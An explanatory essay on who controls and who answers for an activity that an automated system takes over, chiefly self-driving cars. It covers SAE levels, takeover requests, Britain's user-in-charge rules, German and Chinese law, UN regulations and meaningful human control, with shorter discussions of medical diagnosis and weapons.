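# Who is in control and who is responsible when an autonomous system takes over an activity

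## Control, responsibility and the boundary of an activity

Machines now carry out whole activities that people used to do themselves, such as driving along a motorway or flying a plane at cruising altitude. Often a person starts the machine, turns to something else, and takes over again later. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about who is in control at each moment in between, who is responsible if things go wrong, and whether the two must be the same party. Most of the law and most of the experiments come from automated driving, but the same problem arises in aviation, weapons, medicine and software agents.

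### One motorway journey

A woman drives to the motorway in dry weather. Once she is in lane, a dashboard light shows that the car's self-driving feature is available, and she presses a button to engage it. She takes out a book. Twenty minutes later, police are directing traffic around a crash. The feature cannot handle this situation, so a chime sounds. This is a takeover request, a signal that she must resume control within a set time. She puts the book down, looks up, takes the wheel and drives the rest of the way.

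The switch from person to system is the handover, and the switch back is the handback. The transition period is the time between the request for the person to take back control and the moment when she should have it. British law calls the request a transition demand and the person in the driving seat, while the feature is on, a user-in-charge.

| Moment | Who drives | Who must watch the road | Who answers for harm |
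|---|---|---|---|
| Before the motorway | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Feature on, driver reading | System | System | Usually the manufacturer |
| Transition period | System, for some seconds more | System, while the driver must respond | Disputed |
| After she takes the wheel | Driver | Driver | Driver, with some dispute about the first seconds |

The last column is approximate. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), an analysis of the car market, the manufacturer is liable while a feature of this kind is driving, but the driver remains liable when using a system she has to supervise. National laws differ in detail.

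Few people can make this journey at present. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have introduced such a feature in the United States, halted the programme because limits on speed, conditions and location held down demand, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). BMW is dropping its version from the new 7 Series. Ford still plans an eyes-off system for 2028, and Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, China, with deliveries planned for 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). A mandatory Chinese safety standard for these systems takes effect in July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Cost explains much of the hesitation, but TimesLIVE also reports that some executives and industry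 experts think passing control back and forth between car and driver is unworkable or unsafe.

### Control, authority and three kinds of responsibility

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary of driving automation that most of the car industry uses, strongly discourages the word "control". Lawyers give it meanings that have little to do with steering, and saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority. The warning is fair, but the word is too common to drop. In its narrow sense, control means carrying out the activity moment by moment, which in driving means steering, setting the speed, and noticing and responding to what happens on the road.

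Authority is the power to decide who carries out the activity and to overrule whoever is doing it. The driver who is reading still has much of it. She chose the destination and the time of travel, which SAE International doesn't count as part of the driving task, and she can take back the wheel as soon as she wants. With a more capable feature, she would have slightly less authority, because in a tight curve or a convoy with small gaps the system may delay returning the wheel until the switch is safe.

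Responsibility has at least three senses. A person or thing is causally responsible for a crash if its action, or its failure to act, helped cause it. Legal responsibility is a consequence the law imposes for the crash, such as a duty to pay or a criminal conviction. The law can impose it on a party that did not cause the crash, as it often does with employers. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame for the crash. Most people think this requires that the person knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have acted otherwise.

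Small changes to the journey can separate control and causation from liability and blame. Suppose the software misreads a stationary lorry while the woman is reading, and the car hits it. The system was in control and caused the crash, but the manufacturer probably pays. The woman is hard to blame, because she did only what the manufacturer told her she could do. Whether any particular engineer deserves blame depends on facts that nobody in the car could know.

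Suppose instead that she has fallen asleep and the chime does not wake her. SAE International states that a user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the person who must respond. The system is still in control but about to lose it, and she cannot perform her duty to respond. Both she and the system contribute to what happens next, and most people would put a large share of the blame on her.

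Responsibility is hardest to assign when the driver does everything right. If she takes the wheel from the system promptly, she may still hit a barrier two seconds later because she has not yet worked out where the other cars are. She was in control, so on a simple reading of the law she is responsible for the crash. But the system brought the car into that situation, and it is not obvious that she could have done better.

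In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed that ability enables control, control causes responsibility, and responsibility motivates control, as Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) summarise it in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*. This fits someone who has been driving for an hour. At the barrier, the driver has control and responsibility but may not yet have the ability.

### Where an activity begins and ends

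An activity is a piece of work with a start, an end, stated conditions and a set of permitted actions. In the journey, the activity starts when the driver presses the button on the motorway. It ends when she takes the wheel back, because she wants to or because the system can no longer continue.

The conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the places, speeds, weather, times of day and kinds of road for which the maker designed the feature. They can be very narrow. S&P Global notes that, until recently, the German systems worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h. The activity was therefore closer to sitting in a traffic jam than to motorway driving. The activity also depends on which actions the feature is permitted to take. A feature that can change lanes carries out a larger activity than one that can only keep its lane, even on the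 same road.

The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. SAE International gives the example of a feature that needs visible lane markings. When the markings fade for a short stretch, the system uses its map and the car in front instead, and the activity continues. When the markings disappear for longer, the system issues a takeover request. Strictly speaking, the car has lost one of its required conditions in both cases. The car's software determines which loss ends the activity, and the person who has let go of the wheel normally learns that it has ended when a chime sounds.

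The ability to perform an activity is also separate from the ability to end it safely. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) points out that a system may be able to drive on a motorway but not handle every failure or every way of leaving the conditions it is designed for. Someone or something else has to handle those cases.

### Trading, sharing and the driving levels

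Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew the basic distinction in a 1978 passage quoted in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). A human and a computer trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share control when they work on it at the same time. The motorway journey is an example of trading control. A steering wheel that pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver also steers is an example of sharing it.

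De Winter and colleagues want to reserve the term "shared control" for cases in which a human and a machine act together on a task that either could, in the right conditions, do alone. People often use the term more loosely, for any arrangement in which the machine is imperfect and the human matters. Under the stricter definition, a warning light does not qualify, because the human still makes the decision and carries it out. A computer that stabilises a fighter aircraft does not qualify either, because no pilot could do that job by hand. A car that steers itself while the driver watches is an example of traded rather than shared control, because one party acts while the other monitors. A single car can combine the two if the driver and the car steer together while cruise control manages the speed.

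The car industry's own scale, from SAE, describes how control passes between driver and system. It sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere that a person could drive), and two of the steps between levels matter for responsibility.

Drivers must watch the system at Level 2 but no longer have to at Level 3. A Level 2 feature steers and sets the speed, while the driver continually supervises and corrects it. Almost all the assisted driving on sale is supervised automation of this kind, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving. At Level 3 the person becomes a fallback user, who need not monitor anything but must be able to respond to a request to take over. SAE International compares her to someone who notices a fire alarm without having been watching it. She must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the system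 makes no request. ISO and SAE International say the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request, which is little time for someone who has been reading a book.

Between Level 3 and Level 4 the need for a human fallback disappears. If the motorway ends and the person is asleep, a Level 4 system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, without help. It may still sound an alert so that she can finish her trip, but safety does not depend on her answer. SAE's revision is the clearest statement of this

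The September 2026 revision of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* describes Level 4 as automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

In practice the second step is less clear than the first, because some Level 3 cars can also stop themselves when nobody responds, though their makers do not guarantee it in every case. Levels apply to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car may offer Level 2 in town, Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 4 in a car park.

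### Sorting the switches

SAE's levels describe what each party should be doing, whereas Lu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology set out to describe what each party actually does. They record who is steering and who is setting the speed, and they rate how closely the driver is monitoring from 0 (asleep, for example) to 1 (fully aware). If a Level 2 driver stops watching the road, she is still the supervising driver in SAE's terms, but in the Delft scheme she has moved to a different driving state without anyone touching a switch.

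They then sort changes of control into six types by who starts the change, whether it is required, and who is in control afterwards.

| Who starts it | Required? | In control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | No | System | She engages the feature on a clear road |
| Driver | Yes | System | She falls ill and hands over |
| Driver | No | Driver | She feels like driving and switches the feature off |
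| Driver | Yes | Driver | She notices a failure that triggered no warning |
| System | Yes | Driver | The takeover request at the crash scene |
| System | Yes | System | Emergency braking when she has not reacted |

Switches of control that the system starts are always required because, on this account, software follows rules and has no preferences. Lu and colleagues see more danger in switches where one party starts the change and the other ends up driving, since the party taking over may be unprepared. The obvious example is a takeover request from the system, but the same problem arises when a driver engages the feature in snow.

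The scheme covers only switches that succeed, so it leaves out the sleeping driver who never answers the chime and the driver who believes that the feature is still on after it has switched off. Engineers call the second driver's mistake mode confusion, a false belief about what the system is doing or about which tasks are still one's own.

### Autonomous at what?

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because these systems obey their users and do not govern themselves, and reserves "full driving automation" for Level 5. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to define autonomy relative to an activity. A system is fully autonomous in an activity if it can perform the whole activity, within the activity's boundary, without a person monitoring it. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met this definition for decades, even though they cannot drive anywhere else.

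Whether the woman's Level 3 feature meets the test depends on where the activity ends. The feature performs the whole activity if it ends with the handback that follows a takeover request. But if driving on a motorway includes coping with a crash scene or a failed sensor, the feature performs only most of it, and she has to do the rest. Much of the disagreement about responsibility starts from where people draw this boundary.

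One view is that responsibility moves with control, all at once, at the start and end of the activity. A second is that a person stays responsible throughout. A third is that human and machine should share control and divide responsibility by degree, and a fourth is that the machine should never hand back control in the middle of an activity. The choice among them depends largely on four disputed questions: whether people can take back control in the time allowed, whether they know who is in control, whether anyone can define an activity well enough to hand it over, and who is blamed for harm near the moment of handover.

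## The view that responsibility moves with control, all at once

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to give it to whoever is in control. The driver on the motorway is responsible for the driving until she switches on the automated driving feature. The company behind the feature is responsible while it drives, and she is responsible again once she takes back the wheel. They are never responsible at the same time. Britain has written a version of this view into law, and China is considering one. The case for it rests mostly on what people can and cannot prevent.

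### The argument from ability

Suppose a lorry sheds part of its load while the woman is reading, and her car hits the load. She did not see it or brake because her eyes were on her book, which the maker had told her was fine and the law allowed. Nobody should be held responsible for harm they could not have prevented. She could not have prevented the crash, so she should not be held responsible for it.

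So far the argument only removes responsibility from the driver. To show that the company is responsible, defenders of the view point out that it could have prevented the crash. It chose the sensors, tested the software and decided on which roads the feature would switch on. It can also correct the fault in every other car of the same model, which no driver can do. If drivers have to pay for crashes, the company has less reason to prevent them.

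This view also makes responsibility easier to prove. After a crash, it is very hard to establish how attentive the driver was, or how much she and the software each contributed to the outcome. It is much easier to establish whether the feature was on, particularly if the car keeps a record. The driver can also know whether it is on before anything goes wrong, which matters if she is deciding whether to open a book.

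Of these points, only the claim about prevention explains why responsibility should move when control does. The point about incentives is a reason to put most of the responsibility on the company, but not necessarily all of it, since a company that had to pay for four-fifths of the harm would still have a strong incentive to improve its software. The point about proof supports any clear rule, and a rule that the driver is always responsible would be even easier to apply.

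Being unable to avoid a crash does not always excuse a driver. People blame a drunk driver even if he could not have avoided the crash when it happened, because he made himself unable to. The woman also made herself unable to brake, by picking up the book, but she was relying on a permission, whereas he broke a rule. The argument therefore excuses her only as far as the permission goes. It does not excuse her if she tricked the car into driving itself on a road where it shouldn't. If the permission was a mistake because the feature was never good enough for that road, the blame falls on whoever built or approved the feature, not on her.

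### A rule for designers

Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who linked ability, control and responsibility in a chain, also proposed a rule about how much of each a party should have. As Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate it, a party's ability to control something should be no smaller than its authority over it, and its authority no smaller than its responsibility:

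responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability here includes skill, perception of the situation, and the tools and time to act, so a car that warns its driver only at the last second reduces the ability of even an excellent driver.

The rule and the all-at-once view agree about the easy cases on the motorway. After an hour of driving by hand, the woman has enough ability and authority to fairly bear full responsibility. While she is reading, she has almost no ability to avoid a collision in the next second, so she should have almost no responsibility for avoiding it.

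But the arrangement also breaks the rule. She can grab the wheel whenever she likes, so while she reads she has nearly full authority and almost no ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly criticize designs that simply leave the human with the final say. A driver who has lost track of the traffic, or whose skills have faded from disuse, can do little with that authority. A designer could fix this by having the car delay the handback until she is watching the road, but she would lose some of her freedom to take over.

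During the transition, her ability increases over several seconds as she puts the book down, looks up and works out where the other cars are. The rule limits her responsibility to what she is able to do, so the limit rises with her ability. Responsibility can switch to her all at once within that limit if the switch comes after her ability has recovered. If it comes too early, she is responsible for more than she can do. The rule therefore allows an all-at-once switch but doesn't require one.

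It also leaves open who bears the responsibility that she can't. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think only humans can be responsible, so in their view that responsibility must go to people such as engineers, managers and users. Lawmakers usually look for a company to hold responsible.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out the all-at-once view in unusual detail. It follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart. The transport secretary may authorise a car only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires one of the car's features to be able to drive it safely and legally with nobody monitoring the car or the road in order to step in immediately. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for towns. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe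 standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

Each authorisation must specify how the user engages and disengages the feature, and where and when it works. If a car has several features, it must be possible to tell which one, if any, is on at any moment. Drawing a single line where responsibility transfers depends on these requirements. Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or the software developer, with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the standard of the test.

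Section 46 of the Act defines the user-in-charge as a person who is in an authorised vehicle with an authorised feature of this kind switched on, and who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The woman with the book meets this definition. If she climbs into the back seat, she keeps a driver's other legal duties until somebody else takes her place or the feature turns off.

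Section 47 gives her immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, including its use of lights and signals. If the car speeds or jumps a red light while she is the user-in-charge, she commits no offence. If she takes the wheel, she stops being the user-in-charge, but she is still immune from an offence that results from something the car did earlier, unless she has since contributed to it by driving less well than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. This partly protects the driver who takes over promptly and hits a barrier two seconds later.

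Under section 48, she loses the immunity in four situations:

- The car has properly issued a transition demand and the transition period has ended.
- The offence concerns where the car has stopped or parked, and she has chosen to get out and leave it there.
- The car has entered a road or zone without somebody paying the toll or charge.
- The feature is on somewhere it shouldn't be because she deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or knew that somebody else had.

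The exception for tampering does not cover software errors. If such an error switches the feature on outside its authorised conditions, she keeps her immunity. Under the Act, the company therefore bears the risk of mistakes about the boundary of the activity, unless somebody has interfered with the car.

The user-in-charge counts as the driver for everything other than the manner of driving. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence about the detailed rules, lists what this means in practice. She must be awake, licensed, within the limits for alcohol and drugs, and in the driving seat. She may take her eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when the car issues a transition demand, but she may not use her phone. The department asked whether to relax any of these prohibitions and whether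 users-in-charge need special training.

### Before, during and after a transition demand

Section 7 of the Act requires ministers to set rules for the transition period. As far as is reasonably practicable, the period must be long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving itself safely and legally throughout. The demand to take over must be perceptible to anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge, including people with disabilities. When the period ends, the car must give a further alert. If the user-in-charge still hasn't responded, the car must deal with the situation safely.

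The Act does not set a length for the period. Suppose it is ten seconds, the minimum in a UN regulation on lane-keeping systems, and the woman never responds.

| Time | What happens | Can prosecutors pursue her for the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | She switches the feature on | Not from this moment |
| 14:12:00 | The car breaks a temporary speed limit | No |
| 14:20:00 | The car issues a transition demand | No |
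| 14:20:05 | The car wrongly crosses a solid white line | No |
| 14:20:10 | The period ends and a further alert sounds | From now on, possibly |
| 14:20:20, version A | The car comes to a safe stop but blocks a lane | Possibly, for the obstruction |
| 14:20:20, version B | The car swerves while stopping and hits a van | No, if the car failed to deal safely with her silence |

Versions A and B differ because of an exception in section 48. The user loses her immunity when the transition period ends, but section 48 restores it if the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with a user who doesn't respond. The company has to build a car that can do this.

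Even in version A, losing the immunity does not make her guilty. Under section 49 of the Act, a court must not treat the car's behaviour as hers if she did not bring it about, so prosecutors would still need an offence that fits what she did or failed to do. The Department for Transport describes her responsibility more strongly, writing that after the period she becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives, including the consequences of not taking over.

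Now suppose she responds by taking the wheel at 14:20:06, and at 14:20:08 the car clips the barrier because it was already too close when she took over. She keeps her immunity if a careful and competent driver would have done no better. But on a literal reading of section 48, the protection stops at 14:20:10, even for an offence caused by the car's earlier driving. This hardly matters for careless driving, since the prosecution has to prove bad driving anyway, but it could matter for speeding, which requires no fault. If she takes over at 14:20:09 from a car that is going too fast, she has one second to slow down before the immunity ends.

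To use the immunity, she must also prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that no transition period had run out. If she argues that the car mishandled her failure to respond, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A transfer point that is easy to prove therefore helps her considerably, provided she can get the car's records.

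### Who pays, and when the Act applies

The immunity covers criminal offences and traffic penalty charges. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, a law firm's guide from early 2026, describes the user as not liable for any loss or damage the vehicle causes, but section 47 does not go that far. Compensation comes under a different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The firm explains that the vehicle's insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, whether the manufacturer or a driver. Victims therefore don't have to wait while companies argue about software, but a driver with complete criminal immunity could, in principle, still face a claim from an insurer.

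Criminal liability does not pass to the company either. A human driver who runs a red light commits an offence. If the car does it in self-driving mode, the user is immune, and the regulator can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Companies can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding it, but regulation replaces prosecution for the driving itself. People who think someone should be blamed for a death on the road may find this unsatisfying, while those who mainly want the software fixed may prefer it.

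Much of this has yet to take effect. The official text of August 2024 lists sections 46 to 52 as not yet in force, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in early 2026 that many of the Act's other provisions were not in force either. Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and without an authorised car there can be no user-in-charge. The call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, left basic matters open, including whether to set a minimum transition period and whether different makes of car should issue their demands in the same way. The government says it aims to bring in the full regime in the second half of 2027.

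### Germany keeps the driver

German law allows the same journey, but under section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a person who activates a highly automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even though she isn't steering. Section 1b allows her to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but she must stay alert enough to meet two duties at any time. She must take over without delay when the system prompts her to, and also when she notices, or obvious circumstances ought to make her notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

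Unlike British law, German law requires her to notice obvious circumstances. Suppose the car starts to weave and other drivers sound their horns, but no chime comes. In Britain she would be immune, because there has been no demand that she take over. In Germany a court could find that she should have looked up, because her responsibility depends on what a reasonable person reading a book would have noticed. This is a much vaguer test than whether a period of time has run out.

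Under German law, the keeper of the car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries whether or not anybody was at fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The driver is liable too unless she can show that she wasn't at fault, which should be easier if she was using the system as the law allows. The manufacturer may later face a claim over a defective product. So the law lets a driver look away and gives her some protection if she does, but still requires her to do some of the watching. The argument from ability makes that requirement hard to defend for subtle failures, which she could not detect while reading, and easier to defend for failures that would be obvious to anyone in the car.

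### China's draft law

China is moving towards the British position, at least for Level 3. In August 2026 the national legislature gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law. According to Legal Daily's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, a discussion among lawyers, the draft includes a special chapter that would for the first time define automated driving in a national statute and settle who is responsible for violations. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) reports that Beijing appears inclined to put liability on the carmaker while a Level 3 feature is active. Lawmakers may still change the draft.

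Chinese courts, by contrast, have firmly held the human responsible when automation requires supervision. Legal Daily recounts a case from September 2025 that the Supreme People's Court has since made a guiding precedent. A man who had been drinking drove out of his residential compound, switched on his car's Level 2 system, used an illegal accessory to defeat its attention monitoring, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. About twenty minutes after he set off, the car stopped and blocked the road. The court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan for dangerous driving. The judges held that he was still the driver because a Level 2 system only assists.

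The software physically controlled that car, but those who think responsibility should move with control can still accept the verdict. On their view, responsibility moves only when the system can take on the whole activity and the person is allowed to stop watching, and neither was true here. The case shows how much depends on whether a feature is Level 2 or Level 3. At Level 2, Chinese drivers get the fines and penalty points even when the system runs a red light.

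Compensation in China is more complicated. Under 2026 guidance from the Supreme People's Court, the ordinary rules on traffic accidents apply first, and victims can also claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. If a defect in an assisted-driving car and a mistake by its driver together cause a crash, the driver and the manufacturer or seller both pay.

A separate mandatory technical standard, GB 44721, covers the cars and takes effect in July 2027. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported in June that drafting was complete and approval was under way. The standard sets safety baselines for different levels of automation and standard test scenarios, and it strengthens user training and information to discourage misuse and excessive trust. It doesn't allocate blame, but the draft traffic law needs something like it, because moving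 liability to the carmaker makes most sense if somebody has checked that the car can do the driving.

### The UN rules and their two kinds of feature

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice on the same requirements because two groups of countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is part of a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is part of a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and has no mutual recognition of approvals.

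Neither route has yet produced binding rules everywhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 could not take effect that soon. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says each country should start its own process for adopting all or part of the global technical regulation, but may decline if it explains why in writing. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

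According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, the rules divide driving features into two classes. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user who will take over on request, while an ADSF-2 feature doesn't. Before an ADSF-1 feature transfers control, it must check that the fallback user is ready. If she isn't there or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. The motorway feature is an ADSF-1 feature. On British roads its fallback user will be a user-in-charge, according to a note in BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in a British standards vocabulary.

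These rules cover the approval of vehicles and leave national law to settle who pays or goes to prison. They test the argument's main factual premise, that the system can do the driving. Within its conditions, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Much of the evidence for this comes from the manufacturer. According to the minutes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and later monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The draft rules likewise set no minimum length for the transition period and required the manufacturer to justify the length it chose. A driver's immunity could therefore end at a moment the manufacturer chose, although a regulator would have to accept the manufacturer's reasons.

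### A diagnosis with no handback

Medicine offers a clearer case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports that she should either see an eye specialist or be tested again in a year. No doctor interprets the images. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's performance when clinics use it as the label directs, and carries malpractice insurance for that purpose. A 2019 American Medical Association policy likewise holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it.

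The argument from ability fits this case well. Many family doctors could not check the result, since they have no training in reading retinal images. The activity also has a clear start and end, and nobody has to take over halfway through. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result and the clinic can refer the patient without hurrying. The clinic is still responsible for testing the right patients and for following up what the software finds. A patient could still sue her doctor despite the company's promise, but the doctor knows that the company has agreed to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

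On a motorway, an autonomous system can hand driving back in the middle of fast traffic to a person who was reading a moment earlier. Cases like this make it harder to defend the view that responsibility moves with control all at once.

### Is the switch really complete?

Critics can object that responsibility never fully left the driver. While she reads, she must stay awake, sober and in her seat, and respond if the car signals her to take over. On this account, the British Act moves most of the responsibility to the company but leaves her a share, which grows suddenly when the transition period ends.

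Defenders reply that driving and being available to drive are separate activities. A surgeon on call at home must stay sober and keep her phone on, and she is to blame if she ignores a call. But she isn't responsible for how her colleague at the hospital treats patients in the meantime. Similarly, the company is solely responsible for the driving, while the woman is responsible only for being available to take over. She can do that while reading, so giving her this responsibility respects the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

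The reply works as long as the law keeps the two jobs separate, which the British Act does until she misses the demand. She then faces possible prosecution for driving offences, as if a surgeon who missed a call became responsible for the operation itself. A separate offence of failing to respond, with its own penalty, would fit the defenders' account better. The problem is clearer if she has a stroke at 14:19, because she then has no ability at all, yet her immunity still ends at 14:20:10. The Act makes no allowance for her, though she would probably escape conviction because English law already has a defence for drivers who lose consciousness without warning.

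In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the UN rules to define the handback more carefully, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The system would keep the car safe until the handback was complete. It would gradually reduce its steering and braking as the user took over, and could increase them again if the car became unsafe. The user would have to be in a position to work the controls, be looking at the parts of the scene that matter for driving, and have responded appropriately. If she didn't meet these conditions in time, the system would cancel the handback and bring the car to a safe state.

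For a few seconds, then, both parties would be acting on the controls, which is awkward for the view that exactly one of them is in charge at every instant. Its defenders can probably accept this, since a law can name a single moment of transfer even when the physical process takes longer. The proposals may even help them. Under the British Act, a person's immunity ends when her time to take over runs out, even if she is still reading a book. If the law instead transferred responsibility once a check showed that she was ready, it could still move all at once, but only to someone able to bear it.

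## The view that a person stays responsible throughout

Many people who work on weapons, medicine and software agents believe that a person stays responsible while a machine works, rather than losing responsibility when it starts and regaining it when it stops. In their view, the woman on the motorway, or some other person, is responsible for the car throughout the journey. German law takes a mild form of this position by treating her as the driver even while she reads. Supporters of stricter forms disagree about what the responsible person has to do while the machine is working.

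### Why a person should answer

The simplest argument is that responsibility has to end with people because nobody can blame or punish a machine. If a court fined a self-driving car or had it crushed, the punishment would fall on the owner.

This argument rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't show that the woman with the book is responsible, because the engineers who trained the software and the managers who released it are people too. A law that holds the company responsible for the driving is about as consistent with the argument as one that holds her responsible.

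A second argument is that someone must be able to intervene. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) starts with a person using a hammer, who knows the rules for using it and can break them in an emergency. People hand over some of the physical work to more complex machines, and with self-driving cars they also hand over the job of following the rules. But a good driver sometimes has to break a rule, for instance by crossing to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues wrote that no one was yet designing cars to make moral decisions, so the human must still be responsible when a moral question arises or when the system meets a situation outside its scope.

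That is a good reason to keep a capable person available, but a weaker reason to hold her responsible. In one of their examples, a car's software fails in a dangerous situation and responsibility passes to the human. A person who has been reading while the car drove is least able to help at that moment.

The third argument bases responsibility on the choice to start. If a farmer burns stubble on a windy day and the fire reaches a neighbour's barn, he is responsible because he chose to light it in that wind, even though he couldn't steer it or put it out. Unlike the other two arguments, this one identifies a particular person, and it still applies after that person has lost control.

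### Supervising, overriding and starting

The view comes in three versions, which give different verdicts when the woman's car hits a load that has fallen from a lorry.

| Version | What the person must do while the system works | Is she at fault for the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant supervision | Watch and correct it | Yes, because she was reading |
| Standing right to override | Stay able to step in | Only if she had a reason to step in and didn't |
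| Responsibility fixed at the start | Nothing | Only if it was careless to engage the feature there |

Constant supervision is easiest to defend where the machine does little by itself. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, cites surgical robots, most of which copy the surgeon's hand movements and let the surgeon override them at any time. Few people doubt that the surgeon is responsible. But a machine that needs constant watching isn't fully autonomous, so requiring constant supervision effectively means not handing over the activity at all.

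The woman can read and still have the right to override the system at any time. How much that right protects anyone depends on whether she notices that something is wrong, and she is unlikely to notice while reading. In the third version, she doesn't need to notice anything after she presses the button.

Calvert recounts that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini made similar distinctions for weapons in 2020. Under "supervised autonomy", humans monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary. Under "boxed autonomy", a human sets its operating limits in advance, and under "denied autonomy", a human controls every critical event. A year later they proposed if-then rules for choosing the kind of control a human must exercise, based on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. Someone still has to write those rules, but this approach seems more sensible than prescribing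 one arrangement for every machine.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the political debate about autonomous weapons in the early 2010s. Campaigners wanted to exclude cases in which a human is formally in charge but only presses a button when a screen tells them to. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a philosophical theory in 2018. Their theory has two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set out as follows:

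- **Tracking.** The system, including the people in it, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand, both technically and morally, what it can do and what effects it may have.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature and not with the humidity, so it tracks only temperature. If an ambulance comes up behind the woman's car with its siren on, there is a strong moral reason for the car to move over. The car tracks that reason if it moves over because of the ambulance and would have stayed where it was without one. For tracing, the relevant person might be an engineer at the company who understands how the car detects sirens, how often it misses them, and what could happen to a patient when it does.

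The car can meet both conditions while the woman looks at her book. Nobody is steering or watching, but the car's behaviour depends on the right reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. Control can therefore be meaningful without anyone exercising it moment by moment. But in an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, someone who supervises an automated car without understanding the traffic rules fails the tracing condition however closely they watch the road.

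Their second example, from hiring, shows that extra time doesn't guarantee this kind of control. Software scores video interviews by the applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. A manager who has the final say could spend a week on the list of successful applicants and still not know why the others failed, and so could not defend any of the rejections. If the scores depend on something irrelevant to the job, the system doesn't track the reasons the employer cares about.

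Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for links in both directions so that an outsider can check the tracing. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the design or use of a system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After any harm, an investigator should be able to find the human decisions that led to it. They also want designers to define where a system ought to operate as well as where it can, because a possible use may not be an acceptable one, such as using a hammer as a weapon.

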